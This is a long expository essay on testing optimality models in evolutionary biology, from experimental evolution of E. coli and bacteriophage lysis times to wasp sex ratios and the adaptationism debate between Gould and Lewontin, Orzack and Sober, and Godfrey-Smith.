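*E. coli* grows on several foods about as fast as flux balance analysis predicts, but on glycerol the standard laboratory strain grows much more slowly than predicted. This could mean the model was wrong about glycerol, or selection had never favoured fast growth on it. In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson tested the second explanation by keeping the bacteria growing on glycerol and repeatedly moving some to fresh medium, so that the fastest-growing descendants took over.

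In 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which shortened the doubling time from three hours to about 75 minutes. The final rate matched the model's prediction, and the result was repeatable.

The prediction was incomplete because flux balance analysis cannot calculate how fast a cell could take in glycerol or oxygen, so researchers have to supply these rates. The match shows that the evolved bacteria turned their food into new cells about as efficiently as the network allows, but it does not explain why they took in food at the rate they did. In two similar experiments, one with bacteria grown on lactate and one with bacteria missing important enzymes, most of the improvement in growth came from faster uptake, according to *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (2013).

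In *Omic data from evolved E. coli are consistent with computed optimal growth*, Lewis, Hixson and colleagues (2010) checked whether evolved bacteria also use the predicted reactions. Measurements of gene activity and proteins supported more than 98% of the reactions active in the model's optimal solutions. This is a lenient test, because a cell can make an enzyme without using it much. The evolved strains had also increased the activity of genes for the predicted reactions and reduced that of genes the optimal solutions did not need, which is more informative.

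### The cost and benefit of digesting lactose

*E. coli* feeds on lactose, the sugar in milk, by making the Lac proteins, which bring lactose into the cell and split it. Making them takes resources that the cell could have used to grow. In *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, Dekel and Alon (2005) separately measured how much making the proteins slows growth and how much using lactose speeds it up, then predicted how much of the proteins a cell should make.

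They measured the cost in bacteria growing on glycerol without any lactose. A chemical called IPTG switches on the Lac genes but gives the cell no food, so it let them raise the amount of protein without providing any benefit. At full expression, the most that the normal genes produce, the bacteria grew about 4.5% more slowly. To measure the benefit, they kept the genes fully on and varied the lactose. Together, the measurements gave the relative change in growth rate:

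change in growth = *δZL*/(*K* + *L*) − *ηZ*/(1 − *Z*/*M*)

Here *Z* is the amount of Lac protein as a fraction of full expression, and *L* is the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre (mM). The benefit is proportional to *Z* and levels off at high lactose concentrations. The cost rises more and more steeply as *Z* approaches *M*, where the proteins would use up resources the cell cannot do without. The fitted values were *δ* = 0.17, *K* = 0.4, *η* = 0.02 and *M* = 1.8.

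The best level is where a little more protein would add as much cost as benefit:

*Z* = *M*[1 − √(*η*(*K* + *L*)/(*δL*))]

With 0.1 mM of lactose, the best level of Lac proteins is 0.42 of full expression. At full expression, using the lactose would speed growth by 3.4% but making the proteins would slow it by 4.5%, so the cell would grow 1.1% more slowly than one without the proteins. At 0.42, the gain is 1.4% and the loss 1.1%, so the cell grows about 0.3% faster than one without them. Below about 0.05 mM of lactose, the cell should make no Lac proteins.

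Dekel and Alon then let populations evolve at different lactose concentrations. Every day they moved a hundredth of each culture to a fresh tube, which allowed about 6.6 generations of growth. They added IPTG to keep the genes switched on, so a population could change its expression only by mutation. Within a few hundred generations, the populations reached expression levels close to those predicted.

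A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare calls the paper interesting but in some ways misleading. The cost measurements stopped at full expression, because the normal genes cannot produce more, and single measurements of growth varied by 3 or 4%, about as much as the whole cost. Averaging 48 cultures reduces this error to about 0.5%, which still leaves room for other cost curves. For example, a cost of 0.010*Z* + 0.035*Z*² differs from the published curve by less than 0.2 percentage points everywhere up to full expression. Above it, the two curves lead to very different predictions:

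| Lactose (mM) | Best level with the published cost curve | Best level with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.11 |

The evolved populations matched the published curve, which is some evidence that the curve has the right shape. But a population whose best expression level was 2.11 might also have stayed near 1 if mutations that double expression were rare.

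*Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* (2011) describes an experiment that found the best level of gene expression without fitting a curve. The researchers fed *E. coli* a sugar that the Lac proteins can digest but that does not switch on the genes for them. They used a separate chemical to set the level of expression, then saw at which level the bacteria grew fastest. In constant conditions, populations again evolved to the predicted level, but lower expression took several hundred generations longer to appear than higher expression. If the experiment had ended early, the model would have seemed to predict increases in expression correctly but not decreases.

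According to the published curve, full expression is best at 0.6 mM lactose. The experiment did not test whether wild *E. coli* were already at an optimum, or whether expression helped and harmed their growth as much as it did in a test tube of glycerol. Both would have to be true before one could infer that the wild bacteria usually encountered about that much lactose.

### When a virus should burst its host

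Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Many multiply inside a bacterium until they burst it, which is called lysis and releases new phages that can infect other bacteria. A phage that bursts the bacterium later leaves more offspring but delays the next generation.

Suppose that the first new phage is complete *E* minutes after infection and that the cell then makes *R* phages a minute until it bursts at time *L*. If a released phage takes *s* minutes to infect another bacterium, the population's growth rate is

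*r* = ln[*R*(*L* − *E*)]/(*L* + *s*)

The growth rate is highest when

*L* − *E* = 1/*r*

Waiting one more minute increases the number of phages in the cell by a fraction 1/(*L* − *E*), while phages already free would increase by a fraction *r*. The phage should burst the cell when these fractions are equal. If *r* is 0.1 per minute, the phage should produce offspring for 10 minutes before bursting the cell. When bacteria are scarce, *s* is longer and *r* is lower, so the phage should wait longer.

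Heineman and Bull (2007), in *Testing Optimality with Experimental Evolution*, tested this prediction with T7, a phage of *E. coli*. Where bacteria were dense, the model predicted early lysis, and the phage evolved a lysis time close to the optimum. Where bacteria were sparse, one population's lysis time did not detectably change, although its genes did, and the other's moved only part of the way towards the optimum.

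Heineman and Bull concluded that the main problem was the trade-off in the model, not a shortage of mutations. The model assumes that an infected cell makes phages at a constant rate for as long as it survives, but T7 does not seem able to sustain this. Suppose *r* is 0.05 per minute, so the model predicts an optimum of 20 minutes of production, but the cell stops making phages after 12. Waiting another 8 minutes would add no offspring. A phage that burst the cell after 12 minutes of production would miss the predicted optimum because the prediction was wrong.

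### Why a population misses its predicted optimum

A population may also fail to reach the predicted optimum because the necessary mutations did not occur, because they had harmful side effects, or because the experiment was too short. In *Optimality models in the age of experimental evolution and genomics* (2010), James Bull and Ing-Nang Wang argue that experiments with well-studied microbes can help distinguish these explanations, since researchers can sequence the evolved organisms and see which genes changed.

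Chantranupong and Heineman (2012) used this approach on two small phages, ΦX174 and ST-1, in *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time*. They moved the phages to fresh bacteria every 20 to 30 minutes, before the bacteria became scarce. They measured the time from the appearance of the first complete phage to lysis, and adjusted the predicted optimum for chance differences in when cells burst.

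| Phage and conditions | Predicted time (minutes) | Evolved time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| ΦX174 on normal bacteria | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| ΦX174 on bacteria lacking the protein SlyD | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| The same, with bacteria about 100 times as sparse | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| ST-1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

ΦX174 evolved on normal bacteria for 34 hours, or about 120 generations. Its growth rate rose from 20.8 to 23.4 doublings an hour, but its lysis did not become earlier. Chantranupong and Heineman estimated that reaching the optimum would have added a further 4.3 doublings an hour. If one of the roughly 100,000 phages they transferred each time had carried a mutation with this advantage, its descendants would have made up half of the population in about four hours, or eight if the true advantage were half as large. Two new mutations also spread during the experiment. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to explain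 why lysis did not become earlier, unless reaching the optimum required several mutations together.

The researchers also tested the phage on bacteria without SlyD, which the original ΦX174 cannot burst. Mutants that could were easy to find, and all the changes in the evolved phages were in the lysis gene, so lysis time can evolve quickly. When put back on normal bacteria, one of these phages burst them in 8.9 minutes instead of 11.4. The difference was not quite significant (*P* < 0.1), but if it is real, mutations for earlier lysis were available and did not spread on normal bacteria, presumably because they were harmful in some other way.

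A possible explanation is that the phage's lysis gene overlaps another gene. The two share a stretch of DNA, but its letters are read in different groups of three for each gene. The second gene encodes a protein that the phage needs to assemble its shell. One of the mutations that restored lysis changed an amino acid in each protein.

Chantranupong and Heineman also considered whether they had miscalculated the optimum. Growing the phage on sparse bacteria raised the predicted time from 5.5 to 8.7 minutes, so the evolved time should have increased even if both predictions were somewhat too low. Instead it was slightly shorter, though not significantly. They concluded that genetic constraints most likely caused the failure, either because the right mutations did not exist or because they had harmful side effects.

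ST-1 moved towards its predicted optimum, with the time from the first complete phage to lysis falling from 10.4 to 8.0 minutes. However, the time before the first complete phage, which is fixed in the model, also fell, from 7.7 to 5.8 minutes. The known lysis gene did not change. The phage had mutations in genes for copying DNA and building its shell and spikes, which may have affected lysis indirectly.

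A population can also evolve close to the predicted optimum by an unexpected genetic route. Heineman, Molineux and Bull, in *Evolutionary Robustness of an Optimal Phenotype* (2005), deleted the T7 gene for lysozyme, an enzyme that helps to break open the host's cell wall. The deletion greatly delayed lysis and the phage grew poorly, but after it evolved, both its lysis time and its growth were close to normal. Most of the recovery came from changes in gene 16, which nobody had thought was involved in lysis. Its protein normally helps the phage's DNA enter a bacterium through the cell wall, and it had evolved to help new phages get out. The optimality model ignored genetics, but it predicted the outcome better than a geneticist could have from the known lysis genes.

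Researchers can avoid waiting for mutations by building the variants themselves. *An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture* (2022) compares strains of the phage lambda that are genetically alike except for their lysis times. Production was highest in strains with lysis times between 60 and 100 minutes, a range that includes the wild strain. This supports the trade-off in the model, but the peak is so broad that the wild strain could have done well with a noticeably different lysis time. The experiment also does not show that a population starting outside this range could evolve to the peak.

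The model may also use the wrong currency. According to *Live and let die* (2026), a phage with a short or unusually variable lysis time can outcompete one that grows faster when each is alone. Growth rate is therefore an unreliable measure of success when phages compete for a limited supply of bacteria. This probably does not explain the results for ΦX174, because bacteria outnumbered phages by about 10,000 to one at the start of most transfers.

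### Fitness that keeps rising

Richard Lenski began the longest-running experiment of this kind in 1988, with twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, which the bacteria use up within hours. *Understanding cellular growth strategies via optimal control* (2023) reports that the experiment has passed 70,000 generations. Frozen samples let the researchers put bacteria from different generations in the same flask and measure which grow faster.

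In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for how fitness had changed over 50,000 generations. One levelled off at a maximum. The other, which fitted better, slows down but has no maximum:

fitness relative to the ancestor = (1 + *bt*)^*a*

Here *t* is the number of generations, *a* is about 0.095 and *b* about 0.005. On this curve, fitness rises by 45% in the first 10,000 generations but by less than 2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. When the team measured those later generations, fitness was still rising and this curve still fitted better. A curve with a distant maximum could look the same so far, so this does not prove that fitness can rise forever.

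It is hard to tell when a population has reached an optimum. At generation 50,000, the curve predicts a gain of only about 0.1% over the next 700 generations, the length of the glycerol experiment. Ordinary growth measurements could not detect such a small change, so a population that seems to have stopped improving may not be at an optimum. Checking whether a trait reaches the value a model predicts is therefore a better test of the model than checking whether growth levels off.

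By that standard, flux balance analysis did poorly in Lenski's experiment. In *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism*, William Harcombe and colleagues compared the reaction rates of ten of the populations after 50,000 generations with those of their ancestor. The bacteria had become much fitter, but their reaction rates had moved slightly away from the predicted optimum. In seven populations that had evolved on lactate for about 900 generations, the rates had moved towards the predicted optimum. The ancestor in Lenski's experiment already used glucose efficiently, while the ancestor of the lactate populations used lactate inefficiently.

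This pattern makes sense if selection favoured fast growth while the model maximised efficient use of food. An inefficient population can evolve to grow faster and use food more efficiently, so the model seems to predict its evolution. Once it is efficient, it can still evolve to take in food faster, which the model cannot predict. The model's success with glycerol may have depended partly on *E. coli* using glycerol badly at the start.

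During a long experiment, organisms can also evolve abilities that a modeller would have left out of the strategy set. Lenski's flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. A model of growth on glucose would have treated this inability as a constraint, which would have been correct for the first 30,000 generations. Some time after that, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate and grew much denser. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. The ability evolved again in a few of them, all from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it easier to acquire.

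The route may also differ between species. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed both yeasts for 10,000 generations and found that they adapted along parallel but distinct routes.

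## Whether a good fit shows that selection shaped the trait for that objective

Outside the laboratory, biologists can seldom watch a trait evolve. They usually have only the trait as it is now and a model whose optimum it matches. To conclude that selection shaped the trait for the model's objective, a biologist needs five premises:

1. The trait matches the model's optimum.
2. The currency stands for fitness, so organisms that did better by it left more descendants.
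3. The trait could vary, so selection had alternatives to act on.
4. The conditions in which the trait evolved resembled those in the model.
5. No other process explains the match.

Zach's crows satisfy the first premise, since they dropped whelks from close to the model's best height. The match does not establish the other four premises. For example, if each crow finds the height by trial and error, learning explains the match, and selection may have favoured only the ability to learn.

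Gould and Lewontin (1979) made the best-known attack on such inferences in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits, explaining each as the best design for some function, and attributing any shortfall to a trade-off with another trait. Dr Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, reasons similarly when he says that noses were made to carry spectacles.

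Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that unavoidably remain when a builder rests a dome on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled each one with a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the builders made the space for it. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are similar by-products, which organisms put to use later or not at all. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould explained that they were criticising the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

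Bialek treats the argument as a caution that biologists can address with measurements and calculations, not as an objection. He notes that it contains no equations and almost no numbers. He also points out that many shapes would have displayed the cathedral's mosaics well but only a few could have supported the dome, so the spandrels are a good solution to the harder problem. Comparing how many shapes could serve each proposed function is a sensible way to choose between the two. But the example also supports much of Gould and Lewontin's argument, because a biologist who had considered only the mosaics would have found an excellent fit and inferred the wrong objective.

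### Matching the optimum

Biologists often disagree about whether a trait matches a prediction, as they have over the sex ratios of parasitic wasps. *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. The sons usually mate close to where they emerge, and the mated daughters fly away. Brothers therefore compete with one another for mates, and in 1967 William Hamilton calculated how many sons a mother should have. If *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place and their offspring mate only with each other, the stable fraction of sons is

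(*n* − 1)/2*n*

To derive it, suppose that one mother produces a fraction *x* of sons and each of the others a fraction *y*. Her success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilise. Per egg laid, this is

*W* = (1 − *x*) + *x*[(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)]/[*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*]

The fraction in the second term is the number of females per male. At the stable value, a mother cannot do better by producing a different fraction of sons from the other mothers, so the slope of *W* with respect to *x* is zero when *x* = *y*. This gives 1 − 2*y* − 1/*n* = 0, which rearranges to Hamilton's formula.

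The formula predicts 25% sons for each of two mothers and 40% for each of five. As the number of mothers grows, the fraction approaches Fisher's 50%. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each. If both have 25 sons, each mother has 75 daughters and her sons fertilise 75 females, for a score of 150. If one mother switches to 50 sons, her score falls to 133, and if she switches to 10, it falls to 137. In wasps, the best fraction of sons for two mothers is a little lower, about 21%, because inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons.

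Jack Werren published sex ratios for these wasps in 1980. One book described the agreement with theory as having "incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) cite this disagreement as a reason to set the standard for an acceptable fit in advance.

They also separated three claims that biologists tend to confuse. The weakest is that selection played some role in a trait's evolution, and the next is that it was an important cause. The strongest is that selection alone is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives available to that kind of organism. Flight is not available to elephants, so their failure to fly away from predators does not count against this claim. Their test requires that the model's numerical predictions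 fit the data and that individuals not differ from one another in ways inconsistent with the model.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The numbers fit, and all individuals fit equally well | Selection alone is sufficient, and the trait is optimal |
| The population average fits, but individuals differ in how well they fit | Selection was an important cause |
| The trend is right but the numbers are wrong | Selection was an important cause |
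| Neither the trend nor the numbers fit | Selection may have played some role |

Requiring a numerical fit can also be too strict. The formula predicts that lone wasp mothers will produce no sons, but they nearly always produce a few. A standard goodness-of-fit test divides by the predicted number, so a single son makes the misfit infinite. Orzack and Sober acknowledge this problem and ask researchers to state which test they used so that others can apply the same one.

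### Group averages and individual behaviour

A population's average can match a prediction even if none of its members do. Suppose two mothers share each site, and half of all mothers always have 10% sons while the other half always have 40%. The average is 25%, exactly as predicted. If the mothers pair up at random, both types have an average score of 150, so neither replaces the other. But a mother with 25% sons would score about 160 in this population. If no such mothers exist, something other than selection must explain their absence, such as a lack of suitable mutations.

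Orzack and colleagues looked for such differences in 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from a single female from the same population. They measured the sex ratio a female produced when she was alone, when another wasp had already laid eggs in the host, and when various numbers of other females were present. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but they differed significantly in how closely they followed them. For the third situation, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the observed and predicted ratios. A perfect match would give 1, and no strain's 95% confidence interval reached 0.95.

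A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a strain that always produced twice the predicted fraction of sons would score 1. A high score would therefore not have shown that the predicted fractions were right, although a low score does count against the model. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection has pushed these sex ratios in the predicted direction without making them optimal. They suspect that the wasps' genetics kept the ratios from reaching the optimum, but say this is unproven.

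A female digger wasp (*Sphex ichneumoneus*) either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, and makes about 12 such decisions in her six-week life. Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen used a model to calculate the stable mix of the two behaviours. In New Hampshire, the observed mix did not differ significantly from the prediction, and the females did not differ significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober therefore accept that the behaviour is optimal there, but the model failed for a population in Michigan.

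The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks because moderate differences between females are hard to detect. When the share of nests a female digs is estimated from 12 decisions, its standard error can be as high as 14 percentage points. Orzack and Sober warn that observing too few individuals favours the optimality model.

In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) objects to treating every difference between individuals as evidence against the power of selection, since selection can itself maintain a stable mixture of types. The objection applies well to Fisher's equal sex ratio in a large population, which does not require every mother to produce an even mix of sons and daughters. It is weaker for two wasps at one site, because a mother who follows the formula would do better there than either extreme type.

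### Choosing a new currency after the first one fails

Biologists seldom measure how a currency affects fitness. More often, they propose a currency because it seems important to the animal, and they trust it more if its predictions fit the data. Gould and Lewontin complained that when the predictions fail, biologists look for another adaptive explanation without asking whether they need one. For example, biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the later explanation may be right, but objected to a method that only ever leads to another adaptive explanation.

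Gould and Lewontin's main example is a study of mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. Before laying, the returning males attacked the stuffed bird and, less often, their own mates. They attacked both less after laying. Barash reasoned that a male risks raising another male's chicks only if the intruder arrives before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had instead learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing it to some males for the first time after laying.

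When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that new mates might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another, and wrote that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

Pierce and Ollason made a similar charge against optimal foraging theory in 1987. They called it untestable because a biologist can always blame a failed prediction on the model and keep the assumption that the animal is optimal. Some migration research is open to this criticism, since researchers revised the time-minimising model after finding that birds left with less fuel than it predicted.

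John Maynard Smith had answered in 1978 that biologists use such a study to test a particular model, including its currency and constraints, and assume that selection has optimised the trait. He and Geoffrey Parker defended the same position in 1990. This describes the honeybee experiment well, since the bees' loads refuted one currency. But if the biologist assumes optimisation, a good fit is no evidence for it. The experiment then supports only the conclusion that, if selection optimised the bees' loads, it more likely did so for efficiency than for rate.

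The assumption also needs support from outside the study. Godfrey-Smith quotes Maynard Smith's admission that optimisation methods are useful only if organisms are well adapted to survive and reproduce. Orzack and Sober go further and argue that a trait's optimality must be proved. They allow a biologist to revise the constraints after a model fails, but only if there are independent grounds for the change and individuals then fit the new model equally well.

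They also reject the general charge of untestability. If adaptive explanations were untestable because people can always invent another, explanations based on chance or constraint would be untestable too, since they are just as easy to invent. Some adaptive explanations can also be refuted immediately. Gould and Lewontin retell Francis Galton's anecdote about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who argued that fingerprint ridges protect the sweat gland openings between them, to which Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges.

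Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that much of this dispute concerns a claim biologists seldom make. A biologist who makes what she calls strong use of an optimality model claims that selection was the only important influence on the trait. Weak use requires only that the model accurately represent selection's part in the outcome. The *Nasonia* results could support the weak use but not the strong one. The weak use may be enough for the inverse problem, since a biologist can learn what selection favoured from the direction in which it pushed a trait, even if the trait never reached the optimum.

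### Whether the trait could vary

Selection can only favour variants that exist, and most new ones disappear by chance. Gould and Lewontin cite the standard result that a new mutation with a small fitness advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the population. A mutation with a 1% advantage is therefore lost about 98% of the time. In small populations, a harmful variant can replace a better one by chance.

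Development also limits what can vary. Changes early in development tend to disrupt everything that follows, and many traits change together. When researchers bred mice for body size alone, brain size also changed, in roughly the proportion found among adults of different sizes within many species. Gould had earlier offered an adaptive explanation for that proportion. These results suggest that the proportion may not need one, because selection on body size would produce it anyway.

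Maynard Smith and other users of optimality models reply that their models already include constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* identifies the role of constraints as a central disagreement, since Gould and Lewontin regard them as alternative explanations to selection, while the modellers regard them as the background against which selection acts. The better description depends on how many options the constraints leave. A female wasp controls the sex of each offspring by fertilising the egg or not, so her biology leaves nearly every sex ratio open and selection can explain the one she produces. If development allowed only one ratio, the constraint would explain it, and a model that included the constraint would fit perfectly whatever currency it used.

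Given enough time, new mutations may remove a genetic constraint. The Encyclopedia describes this as a possible way to reconcile optimality models with genetics, but how often the right mutation appears while conditions remain stable is an empirical question. Even in a constant environment, the phage ΦX174 failed to reach its predicted lysis time, probably because of genetic constraints.

Measuring heritable variation in living animals helps, but a lack of variation could mean that selection eliminated every alternative, as the optimality model implies, or that no alternatives ever existed.

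### Past conditions and the evidence of other species

An adaptation is present because selection favoured it in the past, so its present usefulness is an uncertain guide to whether selection shaped it. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the human appendix as an example of an adaptation that no longer helps, because people no longer need to digest cellulose. A model of its current benefits would fail, although selection did shape it. A trait can also be useful in a way that does not explain why it evolved. A label beside a life-size *Tyrannosaurus* in a Boston museum suggested that its tiny front legs helped it to get up. Even if they did, this would not explain why they were tiny. Its ancestors had longer front legs, and Gould and Lewontin suspect that the legs shrank as a by-product of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

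Comparisons with other species can show what a trait was like before it changed, and whether it changed before or after the conditions that supposedly favoured it arose. If a group of bees had wide lenses long before any of them flew at night, selection for night vision could not explain how the lenses became wide, though it might explain why they stayed that way.

Species in similar conditions can also serve as repeated trials. Suppose five lineages of bees independently began flying at night, and in each lineage the lenses then became wider relative to the body. If wider and narrower were equally likely by chance, all five would become wider only about 3% of the time. As with the finches' beaks, five species that inherited wider lenses from one ancestor would count as one trial.

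Comparing species can also test one objective against another. In many primates, males are larger than females, which could help males fight rivals or allow the two sexes to eat different foods. Godfrey-Smith describes a 1977 comparison in which Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey found more support for competition between males than for differences in diet. Maynard Smith used their study as a model of how to test an adaptive explanation.

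Leroi and colleagues (1994) argue that comparing species is not enough to identify an adaptation, even if biologists know which species have the trait, how well it performs and what conditions each species lives in. Some biologists had hoped that such data would make it unnecessary to measure selection. For example, wide lenses could evolve repeatedly in night-flying bees because selection favoured some other trait that develops along with them. Comparing species makes it less likely that the match is a historical accident, but biologists need experiments or measurements of selection in living populations to separate the trait from others that change with it.

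### Other processes that could produce the match

A trait can be well designed even if selection did not act on it directly. Many corals and sponges have shapes that suit the currents around them, but genetically identical parts of one colony grow into different shapes in different places because the current shapes each part as it grows. Selection did not produce the individual shapes directly, though it may have favoured the ability to respond to the current.

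Gould and Lewontin took their best biological example of by-products from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher. Many molluscs have V-shaped patterns in their ridges, colours or minerals, which probably arise from the way the shell grows. Most seem to be useless. Some clams with V-shaped colour patterns live buried in mud, and others have a thick outer covering that hides the colours. In a few species the pattern has a use. One flattened clam has triangular windows of translucent shell that let in light for the algae living beneath them. Seilacher noticed that the pattern varies much less between individuals where it has a use. This is a clue to function, because selection should eliminate variants that perform a function badly, while an unused by-product can vary freely. But a useful trait can also vary a great deal, as the flat optima of nervous systems show.

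Even when selection clearly produced a good result, it may not explain which of several good results a population has. On windy coasts in the Bahamas, populations of the land snail *Cerion* have evolved white, thick, squat shells through 12 combinations of developmental changes. An optimality model might predict this type of shell, but the combination found in a population probably depends on which changes happened first.

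Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher argued in 1996 that Orzack and Sober's test is biased towards selection because a model that includes only selection passes if it fits the data, even if a model without selection would fit just as well. Orzack and Sober had written that such cases need further evidence, but Godfrey-Smith agrees with Brandon and Rausher that the main statement of the test omits this requirement. He proposes comparing models of similar complexity, one based on selection and others on drift or development, to see which predicts best.

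The human sex ratio shows why the rival models matter. Orzack and Sober tentatively accept it as optimal because the sexes are about equally common at the age when people begin to reproduce, and comparisons of families have found no genetic variation in the ratio. But about half of a man's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which would produce roughly equal numbers of boys and girls without any selection on the ratio. They reply that significantly more boys than girls are born, so the chromosomes cannot be the whole explanation. That is true, but it does not show that selection adjusted the surplus of boys to offset their higher death rate. A model with equal numbers of X and Y sperm and a small, unselected bias at conception or during pregnancy could fit the same figures.

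### Pooling results across many traits

Orzack and Sober hoped to apply their test to 40 or 50 traits to find out how often selection alone is a sufficient explanation. If 45 out of 50 proved optimal, they would accept that most traits are. Of the hundreds of published tests of optimality models they had looked at, only two sets of studies, those on *Nasonia* and the digger wasps, met both of their requirements. They thought biologists might complete the project within about ten years. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, reports that 28 years later nobody had carried it out.

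If the 50 traits were a random sample, 45 successes would put the true proportion between about 78% and 97%. Zhang argues that no such sample is possible, because there is no agreed list of traits to draw from. Biologists cannot say how many traits a wasp has, or whether the eyes of two species count as one trait or two. A sample of traits that biologists have already studied would partly reflect their interests, since people who look for good design are more likely to find it.

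Brandon and Rausher also object that whether selection is a sufficient explanation can depend on when the explanation starts. Suppose that chance eliminates the best of three variants and selection then spreads the second best. Selection is a sufficient explanation of this outcome only if the biologist starts after the loss. Brandon and Rausher suggest starting when all the relevant variants existed.

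Zhang accepts this for a single trait but argues that it makes the pooled result hard to interpret. Lenski's bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate within two decades, whereas the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, may have been adapting its vision to dim blue light for 200 million years. Counting each as one success treats very different amounts of evolution as equal. This is a problem for claims about the overall importance of selection in the history of life. It matters less for estimating how often optimality models succeed for a well-defined group of traits, such as the sex ratios of parasitic wasps.

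Even a reliable estimate of how often optimality models succeed would not show which objective selection favoured in a particular case. If 90% of foraging behaviours were optimal for some currency, a biologist would have better grounds for assuming that a bee's behaviour was too, but would still have to find out whether the bee's currency was its rate of energy gain or its energetic efficiency.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

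Godfrey-Smith argues that the debate has lasted so long partly because people use "adaptationism" for three different views, each of which could be true without the others.

Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is so powerful, and constraints so few, that biologists can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone. Optimality studies and comparisons between species can both provide evidence for or against this claim about nature. A single good fit supports it for one trait at most.

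Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the most important problem in biology, and that selection explains it. Someone could hold this view while believing that selection explains only 1% of genetic change, if that 1% includes the changes that produced the eye. Biologists can investigate whether selection can produce apparent design, but no measurement could show that apparent design is more important than the rest of biology. Motoo Kimura, who argued that most genetic change at the molecular level is neutral, thought it too narrow to dismiss such change as unimportant because it plays no part in adaptation.

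Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for good design first. Ernst Mayr defended it by its record, crediting every advance in physiology to the question of what an organ is for. The advice can be useful even where selection has not produced the optimum, because the size and direction of the difference between the observed trait and the predicted optimum may reveal a constraint that the model left out, as with the lysis time of the phage T7. Gould and Lewontin's bluebird example counts against the advice, because looking for good design led two groups of researchers to adaptive explanations for opposite results.
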